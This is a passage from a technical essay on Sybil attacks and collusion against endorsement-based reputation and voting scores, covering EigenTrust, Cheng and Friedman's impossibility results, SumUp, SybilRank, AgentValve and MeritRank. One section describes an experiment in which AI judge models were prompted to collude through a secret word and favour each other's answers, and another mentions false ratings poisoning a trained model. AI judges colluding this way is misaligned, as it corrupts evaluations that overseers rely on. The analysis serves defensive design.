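estimate = (n₁s₁ + βn₂s₂)/(n₁ + βn₂)

Here n₁ is the number of tasks the agent has done in the skill that matters, s₁ is its success rate at that skill, n₂ and s₂ are the same for the related skill, and β is the weight given to the related record. If the agent has never tried the skill that matters, n₁ is zero, β and n₂ cancel, and the estimate equals s₂. An agent can therefore get a perfect score at a hard skill from a single success at an easy related one, however small β is.

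A test of this attack used the published results of 14 real AI agents working in everyday apps. An attacker with perfect results in a note-taking app and no experience with the phone app took over all the phone tasks. The loss from choosing the wrong agent, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0 to 0.94. Limiting how many tasks an agent could report didn't help, because one reported task was enough. Learning from the data which skills go together didn't help either, because honest agents who were good at notes also tended to be good with the phone.

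The successful defence was to borrow no trust for an agent with no direct record in the skill. An attacker could get round this rule by trying one phone task and failing it, but then needed 64 successes at note-taking to win. With β = 0.1, those successes count as 6.4, so the estimate is 6.4/7.4, or 0.86. After two failures, the same 64 successes gave an estimate of only 0.76, which wasn't enough.

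This rule suits tasks that a program can check. Xia and Wang exclude work that people judge by taste, such as summaries and translations, where collusion among raters becomes a problem again. For human feedback, a rater's direct record in a subject would consist of their earlier ratings there, and colluding friends could approve those too.

### Starting again under a new name

In this attack, a new account with eight successes at note-taking captured the phone tasks just as well as an established account with 24. An attacker whose account has a bad record can therefore abandon it and continue with a new one, which researchers call whitewashing.

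Under EigenTrust, an attacker neither gains nor loses by replacing an account that has a bad record with a new one, since both get zero. Simone and colleagues warn that systems based on negative ratings are especially vulnerable, because a new account has none. They want newcomers to be neither rewarded nor punished, which is hard when accounts are free. Any weight given to newcomers also goes to new fake accounts, but without it, a genuine expert's feedback doesn't count until someone vouches for them.

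### AI judges that favour a secret word

Collusion is also possible when the voters are AI models. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) uses EigenTrust to measure how well language models live up to a set of values, such as kindness. Two models answer the same question, and a third decides which answer fits the values better. The judge doesn't know which models wrote the answers, and the writers don't know the criteria. EigenBench turns each judge's decisions into shares of trust for all the models and runs EigenTrust on those shares. The method assumes a kinder model is also a better judge of kindness.

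To test resistance to collusion, Chang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 Mini three ordinary personas, one neutral, one corporate and one Taoist. They then added one to five identical colluders, instructed to put the word "plebeian" in their answers and to prefer any answer that contained it. The word let the colluders recognise one another even though the judges saw no names. The colluders' scores rose quickly as their number grew. The researchers report that the ordinary personas' scores were "relatively unaffected", even when the colluders were in the majority.

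That finding covers only how the three honest personas compared with one another. Before plotting their scores, the researchers rescaled them to add up to 1. Suppose the personas start with 36%, 33% and 31% of the total weight, and colluders then take 70% of it. The honest shares drop to 10.8%, 9.9% and 9.3%, but rescaling returns them to 36%, 33% and 31%, so the graph would look the same whether the honest personas had kept most of the weight or lost it.

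The relative order of answers without the secret word could also stay stable if the colluders controlled the result. All the personas ran on the same model, so the colluders may have ranked those answers much as the honest judges did.

The colluders didn't always follow their instructions, and the researchers expect that with a more forceful prompt, they would dominate once they were in the majority. Simple arithmetic suggests that even a minority could. The basic version of EigenBench has no restarts, so if the colluders give a share c of their trust to their own group and the others give it a share h, the group's total weight is

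S = h/(h + 1 − c)

Attackers can raise their scores by endorsing one another when each endorsement is weighted by the endorser's own score. If colluders and other participants both give 30% of their trust to colluders, the colluders hold 30% of the weight. If the colluders raise their share to 90% while the other participants' share stays at 30%, they hold 75% of the weight. If they gave all their trust to one another, they would hold all of the weight.

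Chang and colleagues also describe a version in which the walk sometimes jumps to scores based on human judges, which works like restarting at seeds. They tried it with six models and two people. If the walk jumped to the human scores 20% of the time, and the people, like the honest models, gave the colluders 30% of their trust, colluders who trusted only each other would earn 68% of the weight. Human seeds would help much less here than in the worked example because the people and the honest models would give the colluders far more trust.

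## Can any endorsement score be proof against fake accounts?

The attacks so far exploited particular formulas, which leaves open whether a better formula could stop them. Mathematicians and computer scientists have studied this question since 2005. Their answers depend on what counts as a gain for the attacker and whether the formula gives any account a special role.

### A higher score or a higher rank

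Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, set out the problem in a form that later researchers adopted. An attacker owns one account, v, and can open any number of fakes. The attacker decides whom v and the fakes endorse but can't change anyone else's endorsements. Write F for the scores before the attack and F′ for the scores afterwards. There are two ways to define a Sybil-proof score:

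- It is value-Sybil-proof if F′(u) ≤ F(v) for every account u that the attacker ends up with. Neither v nor any fake can score more than v did at the start.
- It is rank-Sybil-proof if every honest account r that started above v, so that F(r) > F(v), also finishes above all of the attacker's accounts.

Tang (2008), in *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems*, points out that preventing attackers from raising their score doesn't guarantee preventing them from raising their rank, or vice versa. An attacker might overtake a rival by lowering the rival's score, or might gain points without rising in rank because everyone above gains more. Score matters most where a site sets a fixed threshold, such as offering faster downloads to everyone above a certain score, while rank matters most in search results and on leaderboards.

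### A copy of the whole network

A symmetric score, such as PageRank with restarts at every account, depends only on the shape of the network. Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric score is rank-Sybil-proof unless it always gives every account the same score.

The proof describes an attack that works on all of them. Suppose that Ann and Bea endorse each other, Max endorses Bea, and nobody endorses Max. Max then opens two fakes, Ann′ and Bea′, and arranges their endorsements to match the originals:

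```
Before:   Ann ⇄ Bea ← Max
After:    Ann ⇄ Bea ← Max → Bea′ ⇄ Ann′
```

Swapping Ann with Ann′ and Bea with Bea′ in the second network leaves the pattern of arrows unchanged, so a formula that uses only the arrows must give Bea and Bea′ the same score. Max started with a lower score than Bea and now owns an account, Bea′, that ties with her. With PageRank and a restart probability of 0.2, Max starts with 0.067, Ann with 0.452 and Bea with 0.481. After the attack, Bea and Bea′ each have 0.244, Ann and Ann′ each have 0.236, and Max's original account has 0.040.

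The same trick works in a network of any size, even if no honest person makes a mistake. The attacker copies every account except v, has the copies endorse one another and v exactly as the originals do, and has v endorse each copy as it endorses the original. Every honest account then has a copy with an equal score, including the accounts that used to be above v.

Attackers rarely need to copy a million accounts. Loiseau's university lecture *Network Economics* (2016) gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric score is rank-Sybil-proof even if the attacker may add only one fake account. Every symmetric score therefore fails on some network, though not necessarily on all. In Tang's example with PageRank, the last-placed of three accounts opened one fake and endorsed only that, which raised its score from 0.21 to 0.41 and moved it into first place.

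Tang also describes the theorem as ruling out symmetric scores that are value-Sybil-proof, but the proof covers only rank. A symmetric score can be value-Sybil-proof if everybody's score shrinks as the network grows. Suppose that each of n accounts gets 1/n, plus 1/n³ if anybody endorses it. In a network of three, an account without endorsements has 0.333. If its owner adds a fake that endorses it, the original account's score falls to 1/4 + 1/64, or about 0.266. Being value-Sybil-proof in this way doesn't help in a vote, because the result depends on each account's share of the total.

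### Measuring from one account

The mirror argument fails if the score is measured from a particular account. Suppose the score is how far Ann trusts each other account. Ann′ is Ann's twin in the drawing, but the formula starts at Ann, so the two halves of the network are no longer interchangeable. Max can't get any trust from Ann because no chain of endorsements leads from her to him or his fakes.

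The theorem does not require separate scores for each user, although Traupman's *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* calls this full personalization necessary for a Sybil-proof system. A single score for everybody also falls outside the theorem if the walk restarts at fixed seed accounts, because the score then treats the seeds differently from other accounts.

A score that escapes the theorem can still be unsafe. EigenTrust has seeds, but in an earlier example a fake account nearly tripled its score by exchanging endorsements with a second fake, because EigenTrust counts every visit by the walk. Tang describes a score that counts only whether the walk reaches an account before restarting. That score is value-Sybil-proof because the walk can follow an endorsement from the attacker's account only after reaching that account.

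Cheng and Friedman's positive result covers a whole family of scores. Each score starts at a chosen account, gives a value to each path of endorsements leading from there to the account it is scoring, and combines the values of separate paths. It is value-Sybil-proof under three conditions:

- Making a path longer never raises its value.
- Adding a path, or raising the value of one, never lowers the combined score.
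- If an attacker splits the trust on one path among several accounts, the pieces never combine to more than the original.

Any path to a fake account has to enter the attacker's group through an honest user's endorsement. Later endorsements only lengthen the path, so they can't add value, and splitting the incoming trust among fake accounts doesn't help the attacker either.

Rank-Sybil-proofness needs a stricter rule for combining paths, which is to count only the best one. A network of three people shows why. The numbers are the strengths of the endorsements, and Vera is the viewpoint:

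```
Vera —6→ Sam —5→ Tess
Vera —4→ Tess
```

One way to score this network is by maximum flow, which treats endorsements as pipes and asks how much trust could flow from Vera to each person. Tess can receive 4 directly and 5 through Sam. The other way is to find the strongest single path, where a path is only as strong as its weakest endorsement. Tess then gets 5, through Sam. Now suppose that Sam withdraws his endorsement of Tess:

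| Score | Sam before | Tess before | Sam after | Tess after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum flow | 6 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Strongest single path | 6 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

Sam can't raise his own score under either rule. Under maximum flow, he overtakes Tess by cutting off the trust that she received through him. Under the single-path rule, her score also falls to 4, but he was already ahead of her. Sam can't overtake anyone this way under the single-path rule. Any path that runs through him to someone else extends a path to him, so it can't be worth more than his own score. Anyone who ranks above him must therefore get their score from a path that he isn't on.

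The single-path rule throws away a lot of information. Somebody with fifty strong endorsements scores no higher than somebody with one equally strong endorsement, even though fifty people are less likely to be wrong. Tang found that, across several formulas, those that best resisted manipulation tended to use less of the information in the network. As a compromise, he proposed mixing a manipulation-resistant score with an informative one, in proportions that designers can adjust.

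### When every fake account can spend trust

Both definitions compare accounts one at a time, so neither measures the combined score of the attacker's accounts. Sam could open ten fakes and endorse each with a strength of 6. Each fake would then score 6, by maximum flow or by strongest path, because the program scores each account separately. Neither definition counts this as a gain, since no account scores higher than Sam's original 6.

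*On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms* (Seuken and Parkes, 2011) studies systems in which people benefit when their fake accounts score well. In a file-sharing network, users upload files for one another, and a program gives priority to those who have contributed more than they have taken. Each of a file-sharer's fake accounts can download files if it has a good score, whereas a website owner who creates fake pages to promote a real one doesn't care how the fakes rank.

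The program has to give people credit for work they did for somebody else, or users could only trade with those they had already helped. Suppose Sam has uploaded files to Vera, so her program counts his reports. Tess, a stranger to Vera, uploads files to Sam. Sam reports this, which raises Tess's score enough for Vera's program to send her files. Sam then opens a fake account and makes the same report about it. If the score doesn't depend on names, the fake account gets the same score as Tess and can download the same files, though it has never uploaded anything.

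This is the core of Seuken and Parkes's proof that such a system can't be Sybil-proof. Besides the rule that names don't matter, they assume that inactive accounts don't affect anyone's score, that a single favourable report can be enough to help a stranger, and that nobody gains by misreporting their work without fake accounts. Vera already has a special role here, so choosing a viewpoint, which avoided the first result, doesn't avoid this one.

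The severity of Sam's attack depends on how much work Sam must do to carry it out. Let ω⁻ be the work an attack requires and ω⁺ the work the attacker gains from it. Seuken and Parkes call an attack strongly beneficial if the attacker gains work without doing any, or if ω⁺/ω⁻ grows without limit as the attack is repeated. If the ratio stays below some fixed number, they call the attack weakly beneficial. They set ω⁻ to zero for Sam's attack, which made it strongly beneficial.

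Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, objected that the attack required work. Vera's program accepted Sam's claims only because he had uploaded files to her, and those uploads should be counted in ω⁻. If one fake account obtains a limited amount of work, and only in return for real work, the attack is weakly beneficial at best, so the 2011 conclusion no longer follows. Stannat and colleagues report that Seuken and Parkes agreed.

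The impossibility result holds again if we also assume that adding a second fake beside the first doesn't lower the first one's score. Sam can then open 1,000 fakes using the same uploads. His uploads stay fixed while the fakes' downloads multiply, so the ratio of downloads to uploads has no limit. A chain of fakes has the same effect if each scores at least as much as the one before. Maximum flow allows both attacks. Stannat and colleagues class it as rank-Sybil-proof, but the example of Sam withdrawing his endorsement disproves this.

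### A limit on introductions

Seuken and Parkes had already begun counting the attacker's earlier work when that reply appeared. In *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust* (2014), they proved that strongly beneficial attacks remain unavoidable if a trusted user can introduce any number of strangers and have all of them served. Like the amended 2021 theorem, this result depends on Sam being able to make unlimited introductions.

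A system that guarantees only that Sam can introduce one stranger can be defended against fake accounts. Vera's program keeps a balance for Sam that rises by one for each unit of work he does for her and falls by one whenever she serves him or somebody who relies on his introduction. If Sam has done 10 units of work and opens three fakes, each supposedly owed 10 units, the fakes can obtain about 10 units in total instead of 30. Opening more fakes doesn't help, because they all draw on the same balance.

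Sam still gains, because the fakes' downloads don't reduce his own score. He can let them use up the balance and then claim his 10 units under his own name. Seuken and Parkes prove that this kind of limited gain can't be removed without giving up something else. One solution is to lower Sam's own score whenever somebody he introduced is served. Sam then gains nothing from an attack, but he also loses credit whenever he truthfully reports that a stranger helped him. Members of an endorsement network would similarly have a reason to stop vouching for good newcomers.

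Stannat and colleagues give conditions that together rule out attacks that are strongly beneficial in terms of scores. An account can have a positive score only if a path of credit connects it to the viewpoint. Fakes side by side may not score more in total than a single one would alone, and the scores along a chain must add up to a finite total, however long the chain is. Two further conditions limit what an account can gain from many paths or from trusted intermediaries.

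These conditions also hurt honest people. If Sam introduces ten excellent contributors, they may have to share the credit that one of them would have received alone. The theorem also guarantees only that the ratio of gain to cost is finite, so the ratio could still be a million.

A limit on endorsement scores protects users only if the benefits an attacker can obtain are limited in the same way. Stannat and colleagues use the example of personalised PageRank, whose scores never exceed 1. An attacker who adds one fake account and links it heavily to the original account may still obtain unlimited work, because others keep serving whoever has the best score.

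Seuken and Parkes (2011) also propose a defence against a small number of fakes. The program recalculates a person's score with every possible group of up to K other accounts left out, then keeps the lowest result. With K = 2, two fakes can't raise anyone's score, because one of the calculations leaves both of them out, but three may succeed. An honest newcomer with only two supporters gets no benefit from them either. With 1,000 accounts to leave out, the program needs about 500,000 calculations for each score. Seuken and Parkes suggest this method for settings where a second identity is easy to get but a third is hard, such as when people can connect from home and from work but nowhere else.

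### From scores to votes

Votes are more like downloads than search results because every fake account can cast one. Suppose honest voters have a total weight of 30 and Sam has a weight of 6, which gives him 17% of the vote. If he opens ten fake accounts that also score 6 each, he controls 66 out of 96, or 69%. The strongest-path score allows this even though it satisfies both of Cheng and Friedman's definitions of sybilproofness.

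Seeded EigenTrust, by contrast, fails the value test, but the attacker's total share in the earlier example stayed at 2% regardless of the number of fake accounts. For weighted voting, limiting that total matters more than either form of Sybil-proofness, though how tight the limit can be is a separate question.

An attacker may also change the result without raising their own score. If Sam and Tess disagree about which of two answers is better and their weights come from maximum flow, Tess wins by 9 to 6. If Sam then withdraws his endorsement of Tess, he wins by 6 to 4, with the same score as before and no fake accounts. The formula would give the same result if he had withdrawn it honestly, after losing faith in her judgment.

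Work accounting has a protection that voting usually lacks, because using trust depletes it. A file-sharer who downloads has to upload again to restore their score, whereas a voter can use the same weight on every question. Designers could copy this by having everyone introduced by the same person share one allowance of votes, but active honest voters would then use up votes that others in the group needed.

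Collusion is a harder problem because the definitions assume that everyone except the attacker keeps the same endorsements. If Bea's endorsement raises Max's score and doesn't hurt her, they can gain by agreeing on it. A score that ruled this out would have to ignore endorsements or penalize people for giving them. Traupman disputes EigenTrust's claim to resist collusion among real users, and the previous section's simulations support him because colluding sellers kept or regained high scores in most of the market frauds.

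*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) instead aims to limit the damage each malicious or incompetent user can do. Its protocol is designed for users who repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. The guarantee is about what happens to honest users, regardless of who has the highest score. It holds for every group of honest users at once, even groups with incompatible tastes. That suits a system in which each person makes their own choices, but a reward model has to give each answer a single score, so it can't satisfy two groups that want opposite things.

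### Who chooses the seeds?

A shared system can resist the copied-network attack only by treating some accounts, called seeds, differently from the rest. Nobody can identify the honest seeds from the endorsements alone, because the attacker can copy every pattern in them, including the pattern around an honest seed. Somebody has to mark the seeds using information from outside the network.

Tang is troubled by the use of trusted accounts, because it is unclear where they would come from and how anybody would check that none was malicious. In *Foundations of Peer-to-Peer Reputation*, Stokkink, Stannat and Pouwelse show why designers accept them anyway. If newcomers start with no credit and nobody may take more than they have given, nobody can receive work at the start, so nobody can do any. Giving a few well-known accounts initial credit solves this problem. It also gives those accounts higher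 status, and Stokkink and colleagues concede that the system is then no longer truly peer-to-peer. *MeritRank* presents a similar conflict among three aims: serving many purposes, requiring no trusted party and resisting fake accounts.

Personal scores avoid the problem because each reader is their own seed. Averaging everyone's personal scores into a shared score brings the problem back, because the average includes the fake accounts' scores too. The average is symmetric again, so the copied-network attack works on it. If every account endorses somebody, the average of all the personal EigenTrust scores equals the score with restarts at every account. With 9,000 fakes beside 1,000 honest people, the fakes would again hold at least 90% of the weight.

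The average would be safe if it included only real people, each counted once, but that requires a reliable list of them. Without one, the operators have to pick the seeds, and their choice can change who wins. In the four-person example at the start, Ada came first when she was the only seed, and Cleo came first when Ben was. Both choices resist fake accounts equally well as long as the seeds are honest, so there is no mathematical reason to prefer one. The members could elect the seeds, but an open election would also need protection against fake voters.

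## How far can an attacker's influence be bounded?

If the seeds are honest, trust can reach fake accounts only through attack edges. A scheme that limits how much trust these endorsements can carry therefore limits the attacker's total influence, no matter how many fake accounts the attacker creates. Researchers call such schemes Sybil-tolerant because they let fake accounts in but cap what those accounts can gain together.

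### The cut argument

Suppose that Vera is the seed and that every endorsement has a capacity, which is the most trust that can pass through it. Ann and Cal, who are honest, each endorse Max with a capacity of 10. Max is the attacker, and he endorses four fakes with a capacity of 1,000 each:

```
Vera —50→ Ann —10→ Max —1,000→ each of four fakes
Vera —50→ Cal —10→ Max
```

Every path from Vera to Max or his fakes uses one of the two endorsements worth 10 each, so at most 20 units of trust can reach the whole group. These two endorsements form a cut, which is a set of links that separates one part of a network from another, and its capacity is 20. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses a similar example to make the point that nothing behind the cut affects the limit. It would still be 20 if Max opened 10,000 fakes or raised the 1,000 to a million.

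The limit holds only if all of Max's accounts share the same 20 units. The previous section used maximum flow to score each account separately, which would still let the fakes' combined score grow with their number. A Sybil-tolerant scheme instead calculates one flow to all the voters together, and each vote uses up capacity on every endorsement it passes through. Once Max's group has cast 20 votes, both attack edges are full.

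This caps the number of false votes but not their share. Max's 20 false votes are 10% of the total when 180 honest people vote, but when only 15 do, his votes outnumber theirs and decide the result.

### Advogato and SumUp

Advogato, a website for free-software developers that opened in 1999, used flow to decide which members to recognise. Developers certified one another, and the program worked outwards from a few seeds:

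1. It gave each account a capacity, which was large at the seeds and shrank with every step away from them.
2. An account that received trust kept one unit for itself and could pass the rest to the people it had certified.
3. The program looked for the flow that gave a unit to as many accounts as possible, and recognised the accounts that got one.

An honest member with a capacity of 5 who certified an attacker could pass on at most 4 units, and so let in at most four fakes. Adding up these limits for every member who made such a mistake gives the limit for the whole site. A mistake by a member next to a seed could let in far more fakes than one by a member at the edge of the network.

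*Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) objects that Advogato recognises only a small set of accounts, so most users could not vote. The paper's system, SumUp, recalculates the flow for each item that people vote on instead of keeping a fixed list of members. The calculation starts from a trusted account called the vote collector. Each user can be their own collector, or the site can choose one for everybody.

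If every endorsement had a capacity of 1, each attack edge could carry only one vote, but a collector who endorses four people could collect only four votes in total. Raising every capacity would let in more honest votes and more false ones. SumUp raises capacities only near the collector, where honest votes converge.

To do this, the program hands out C tickets, where C is roughly the number of honest votes it expects. Suppose C is 6 and the collector endorses two people. Each gets three tickets, keeps one and splits the other two among the people they endorse one step further out. If one of them endorses three such people, two get a ticket and the third gets none. Beyond the collector's own endorsements, the capacity of an endorsement is one plus the number of tickets that passed along it, so it is one where the tickets have run out.

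Most attack edges should lie in this outer area, because C is small compared with the network. Tran and colleagues calculate the average for a well-connected network of n accounts in which attack edges fall at random. If L accounts are at a certain distance from the collector, an attack edge lands at that distance with probability of about L/n. It would find at most about C/L tickets there, so each distance adds at most C/n to the average. Tickets travel only about log C steps, because the number of accounts grows quickly with distance. The average attack edge can therefore carry about

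1 + (C/n) log C

false votes, leaving out a constant. With a million accounts, 1,000 tickets and twice as many accounts at each step, this is about 1.01.

In simulations on the YouTube and Flickr social networks and an artificial network, SumUp let in about one false vote per attack edge, even when a tenth of honest users voted. It collected more than 90% of the honest votes when fewer than 1% of users voted, and more than 80% when a tenth voted. It set C by starting at 100 and doubling it whenever the number of votes collected exceeded half of C.

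Some cases are worse than the average. In one simulation, an attacker who held one of the collector's four endorsements cast 800 false votes on the first item and outvoted 400 honest users. SumUp lets the collector mark such votes as bogus. It then penalises every endorsement on the path to a bogus vote, because if it penalised only the last one, the attacker could replace the fake account behind it. Penalised endorsements receive fewer tickets, and the program eventually removes them. The attacker's 800 votes fell to 97 after one round and to zero after about 22, while the collector still received more than 80% of honest votes.

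This works for votes that are provably wrong, such as praise for a corrupted file. Tran and colleagues say that a collector who acts for everyone should give only this kind of objective feedback. Using feedback against unusual opinions would take votes away from the people who hold them and from others who depend on the same endorsements.

SumUp also lets members gain a few extra votes by cheating. An honest member with three endorsers casts one vote, but the same member could open two fake accounts and cast three, one through each endorsement. SumUp limits this gain by ignoring most endorsements beyond the third for any account.

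Tran and colleagues also applied SumUp to old votes from Digg, a site where users voted news stories onto the front page, with Digg's founder as the collector. For 0.5% of the popular stories, SumUp collected less than half the votes. The researchers inspected 30 of these stories and found signs of manipulation in about half, such as many voters who had registered on the day the story appeared. Most of the missing votes came from accounts outside the main network. Such accounts cast about 12% of all Digg votes. SumUp would also have excluded the votes of genuine readers whom nobody followed.

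### AgentValve

SumUp limits false votes on one item, so an attacker can cast the same number on the next. AgentValve carries losses forward. It governs payments between AI agents, which are programs that hire and pay other programs. Each endorsement has a capacity in money, and a payment uses it as follows:

1. The buyer finds one or more chains of endorsements leading to the seller, with enough free capacity to cover the price.
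2. A program on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, checks the chains, transfers the money and reserves the same amount on every endorsement it used.
3. The buyer rates the work. A good rating frees the reserved capacity and adds the price to the buyer's direct endorsement of the seller. A neutral rating only frees the capacity, and so does a missed deadline. A bad rating destroys the reserved capacity.

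If honest agents give Max's group two endorsements worth $10 each, their payments to the group can't put more than $20 at risk at any moment. If they lose the full $20 and report the loss, the group can't get any more through those endorsements.

Zhang, Luo and Kate added up to 10,000 fake identities behind a fixed set of attack edges. The amount of money flowing to the fakes didn't change under AgentValve, but it grew 10,000-fold under two comparison systems that counted praise from anywhere in the network. The test confirms that the program enforces the cut, but it didn't let the attackers try to win more endorsements.

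Some payments by honest agents fail. In a network of 1,055 agents built from real Ethereum transactions, 44% of test payments were impossible because no combination of chains had enough capacity. Half of all payments went through under the loosest limits tested on the length and number of chains. All payments went through on a larger artificial network in which every agent endorsed six others, so the share of payments that fail depends on how densely agents endorse one another.

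Attackers can also pose as buyers. They first pay honest sellers to earn endorsements, then complain falsely about later purchases, which destroys capacity between honest agents. AgentValve limits a chain to H endorsements, so each dollar the attackers pay to honest agents can destroy at most H − 1 dollars of honest capacity. With H = 6, spending $10 could destroy up to $50. Attackers can also keep capacity out of use by leaving purchases unrated until the deadline.

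Zhang, Luo and Kate stress that the guarantee covers the money at risk at one moment, not the total lost over time. Good ratings enlarge the attack edges. If buyers don't notice bad work before the deadline, the capacity becomes free again and they can lose $20 repeatedly.

### Spending endorsements on feedback

A feedback system could treat ratings the way AgentValve treats payments. To count a rating, the program would find a chain of endorsements from a seed to the rater and reserve one unit of capacity on each endorsement. If the rating later passed a check, those units would become available again. If the check showed that the rating was dishonest, the units would be permanently removed, and everyone on the chain could support fewer ratings in future. With two attack edges of capacity 10 each, an attacker could have up to 20 unchecked ratings at once, however many accounts they created.

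Checking ratings is the hard part, because a dishonest rating is much harder to prove than bad work. If unchecked ratings free their capacity after a deadline, the attacker can use the same 20 units again. Ten rounds would supply the 200 false ratings that made the Zephyr model repeat invented facts in the experiment by Hillel and colleagues. A rating also continues to affect a trained model after its capacity is freed, so a limit on ratings at one moment is a poor guide to the damage to the model.

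If capacity were never refilled, the total number of false ratings would have a firm limit, but honest raters would run out of capacity too, the most active first. A compromise would be to refill capacity every month and audit a random sample of ratings. With two attack edges, each with a capacity of 10, that would allow 240 false ratings a year, minus whatever the audits caught. Whether that is a small number depends on how many honest ratings cover the same subject.

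### Short walks from honest accounts

SybilGuard, SybilLimit and SybilRank use random walks instead of flows. They run on networks of mutual connections, such as friendships, and work because a short walk from an honest account rarely crosses into a group of fake accounts.

A network of a million honest accounts with ten friends each has ten million possible steps from one friend to another. At each step, a typical walk has about a one in ten million chance of crossing any particular attack edge. With 1,000 attack edges and 20 steps, the chance of ending up among the fakes is at most about 0.2%. With 100,000 attack edges, it could be 20%.

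In SybilGuard (2006), each account decides for itself whether to accept another. Both accounts send out long walks, and the first accepts the second if their walks meet. Walks that reach an account from the same friend always leave it towards the same friend, so all the walks that come out through one attack edge follow the same route from there. Capping the number of accounts that can use a route therefore limits the fakes that honest accounts accept to about √n log n per attack edge, where n is the number of honest accounts.

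SybilLimit replaces SybilGuard's long walks with many short ones of about log n steps. One account accepts another if a walk from each ends on the same connection, and it spreads its acceptances over its walks so that no single walk can let in many fakes. This lowers the limit to about log n fakes per attack edge. As a network grows from 10,000 people to a million, SybilGuard's limit rises fifteenfold, while SybilLimit's rises by 50%.

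Tran and colleagues report that SybilLimit lets in 10 to 30 fakes per attack edge in a network of a million users. In their test on the YouTube network, SybilLimit let in about 30 per edge, while SumUp let in about one false vote per edge when fewer than a tenth of honest users voted. SumUp does better because it needs only enough capacity for the people who vote on one item, whereas SybilLimit has to admit everybody. If everybody votes, SumUp's proven limit is about log n per edge, like SybilLimit's, although SumUp still did better in the test.

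SybilRank produces a ranking, so the operators of a social network know which accounts to inspect first:

1. Put all the trust on the seeds.
2. In each round, have every account split its trust equally among its friends. Stop after about log n rounds.
3. Divide each account's trust by its number of friends, and rank the accounts by the result.

Unlike EigenTrust's walk, this one never restarts, so it has to stop early. Otherwise, trust would eventually spread evenly over all the friendships, including those among the fakes. After about 20 rounds in the million-account network, trust has spread through the honest part but has had little time to reach the fakes. Each honest account then holds about one ten-millionth of the total trust per friend.

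An average attack edge leaks about one ten-millionth of the trust per round, or 20 times that in 20 rounds. That is enough for 20 fakes with one connection each to score as well as an honest account. If the attacker creates more fakes, they share the same trust and rank lower. The number of rounds is about log n, so about log n fakes per attack edge can rank among honest accounts.

All three limits have to be multiplied by the number of attack edges. At 20 fakes per edge, 50,000 attack edges would allow a million well-ranked fakes, as many as there are honest accounts. The guarantees therefore depend on attack edges being rare, but attackers on real social networks have sometimes obtained many.

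### Honest groups that look fake

The other assumption is that honest accounts are well connected, so the endpoint of a short random walk barely depends on its starting point. Researchers call such a network fast-mixing. But real communities often form separate clusters, for example by language or profession.

Suppose 1,000 honest speakers of a minority language each have ten friends within their group, but the group has only five friendships with outsiders in total. If all the SybilRank seeds are outside the group, those five friendships let in no more trust than five attack edges would. That trust is spread over 1,000 people with ten friends each, so they score about 1% as much as other honest people. A program that uses only the friendship network can't distinguish this group from 1,000 fake accounts with five attack edges, because the two networks have the same structure.

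Placing a seed in every community solves this for the communities that the operators know about. To place the seeds, they have to find out which clusters contain real people, and they will miss some. A seed in a cluster of fake accounts would give the attacker a large share of the trust.

Strict rules for endorsements can make the clusters worse. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues, 2018) discusses experiments by Mohaisen, Yun and Kim, who compared networks built on real acquaintance, such as co-authorship, with looser ones like Facebook. Random walks mixed quickly in the looser networks even from the worst starting points, while in the acquaintance networks they mixed quickly on average but slowly from the worst starting points. If a site tells members to endorse only people they know well, attack edges should become rarer, but more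 honest members may end up in parts of the network that receive little trust.

A program can avoid part of the problem by giving each user a list of only as many well-connected accounts as they need, starting with those best connected to them, instead of classifying every account. This suits someone looking for 50 trustworthy reviewers, but not a vote that should include everybody.

### MeritRank's decay rules

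*MeritRank* is a scheme for online organisations that share out money according to members' contributions. It limits the ratio of gain to cost from the previous section, with both measured in scores. However many fakes an attacker creates, their combined score may be at most a fixed multiple, c, of the score the attacker earned by real work.

The scheme modifies existing scores with three kinds of decay. Transitivity decay reduces trust with every step away from the starting account, as a restart probability does. With a decay of 20%, even an endless chain of fakes behind an account that scores 1% can't total more than 4%, so c is 4 for this attack. A decay of 50% lowers c to 1, but it also lowers the scores of distant honest members, as a higher restart probability would.

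Connectivity decay lowers an account's score when almost all the walks that reach it pass through one intermediary. This penalizes fake accounts, which usually depend on the account for which the attacker earned real endorsements. It also penalizes an honest newcomer with a single sponsor, who can avoid the penalty by finding a second sponsor in another part of the network. An attacker can do the same, but has to win more real endorsements.

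Epoch decay makes old endorsements count less than new ones. The researchers tested all three kinds of decay on more than 150 weeks of interactions among members of MakerDAO, an organisation that runs a cryptocurrency lending service. Transitivity and connectivity decay limited the attacks well, but epoch decay made them more profitable. This is probably because fake accounts can renew their endorsements of one another without effort, while honest endorsements fade unless people keep working together.

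In *Web3Recommend*, Madhwal and Pouwelse (2023) added MeritRank's decays to a program that recommends songs on a music-sharing app. They report that stronger decay didn't greatly reduce the relevance of recommendations based on honest accounts. But it is more serious for a person's feedback to stop counting than for a music listener to miss a few distant accounts.

### The lowest score from several seeds

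Most of these methods favour accounts near the seeds. Farach-Colton and colleagues define a measure for each side of this trade-off between protection and accuracy.

Spam resistance measures how well a score limits an attacker's influence. The attacker can create fake accounts for free and take over real accounts at a price, but can't take over the seeds. The operators set the prices, which represent how hard they make each account to capture, for instance by having someone watch it. The prices of all accounts other than the seeds add up to 1. A score has a spam resistance of σ if the operators can set the prices so that an attacker who spends C never gets more than C/σ of the total score.

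EigenTrust with one seed has a spam resistance equal to its restart probability, a, if the operators set prices in proportion to scores. At a = 0.2, an attacker who spends 0.01 gets at most 5% of the total score, because a walk that enters the attacker's group stays there for at most 1/a steps on average. A site could get perfect resistance by giving all the weight to the seeds, but then nobody else's feedback would count.

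Distortion measures how far an account's score departs from its reference score, which is the share of time that a walk without restarts would spend at that account. If the score is x and the reference score is r, the distortion is the larger of x/r and r/x. The distortion of the whole ranking is the highest distortion of any account. Differences between scores below a small threshold don't count, because they hardly affect the ranking.

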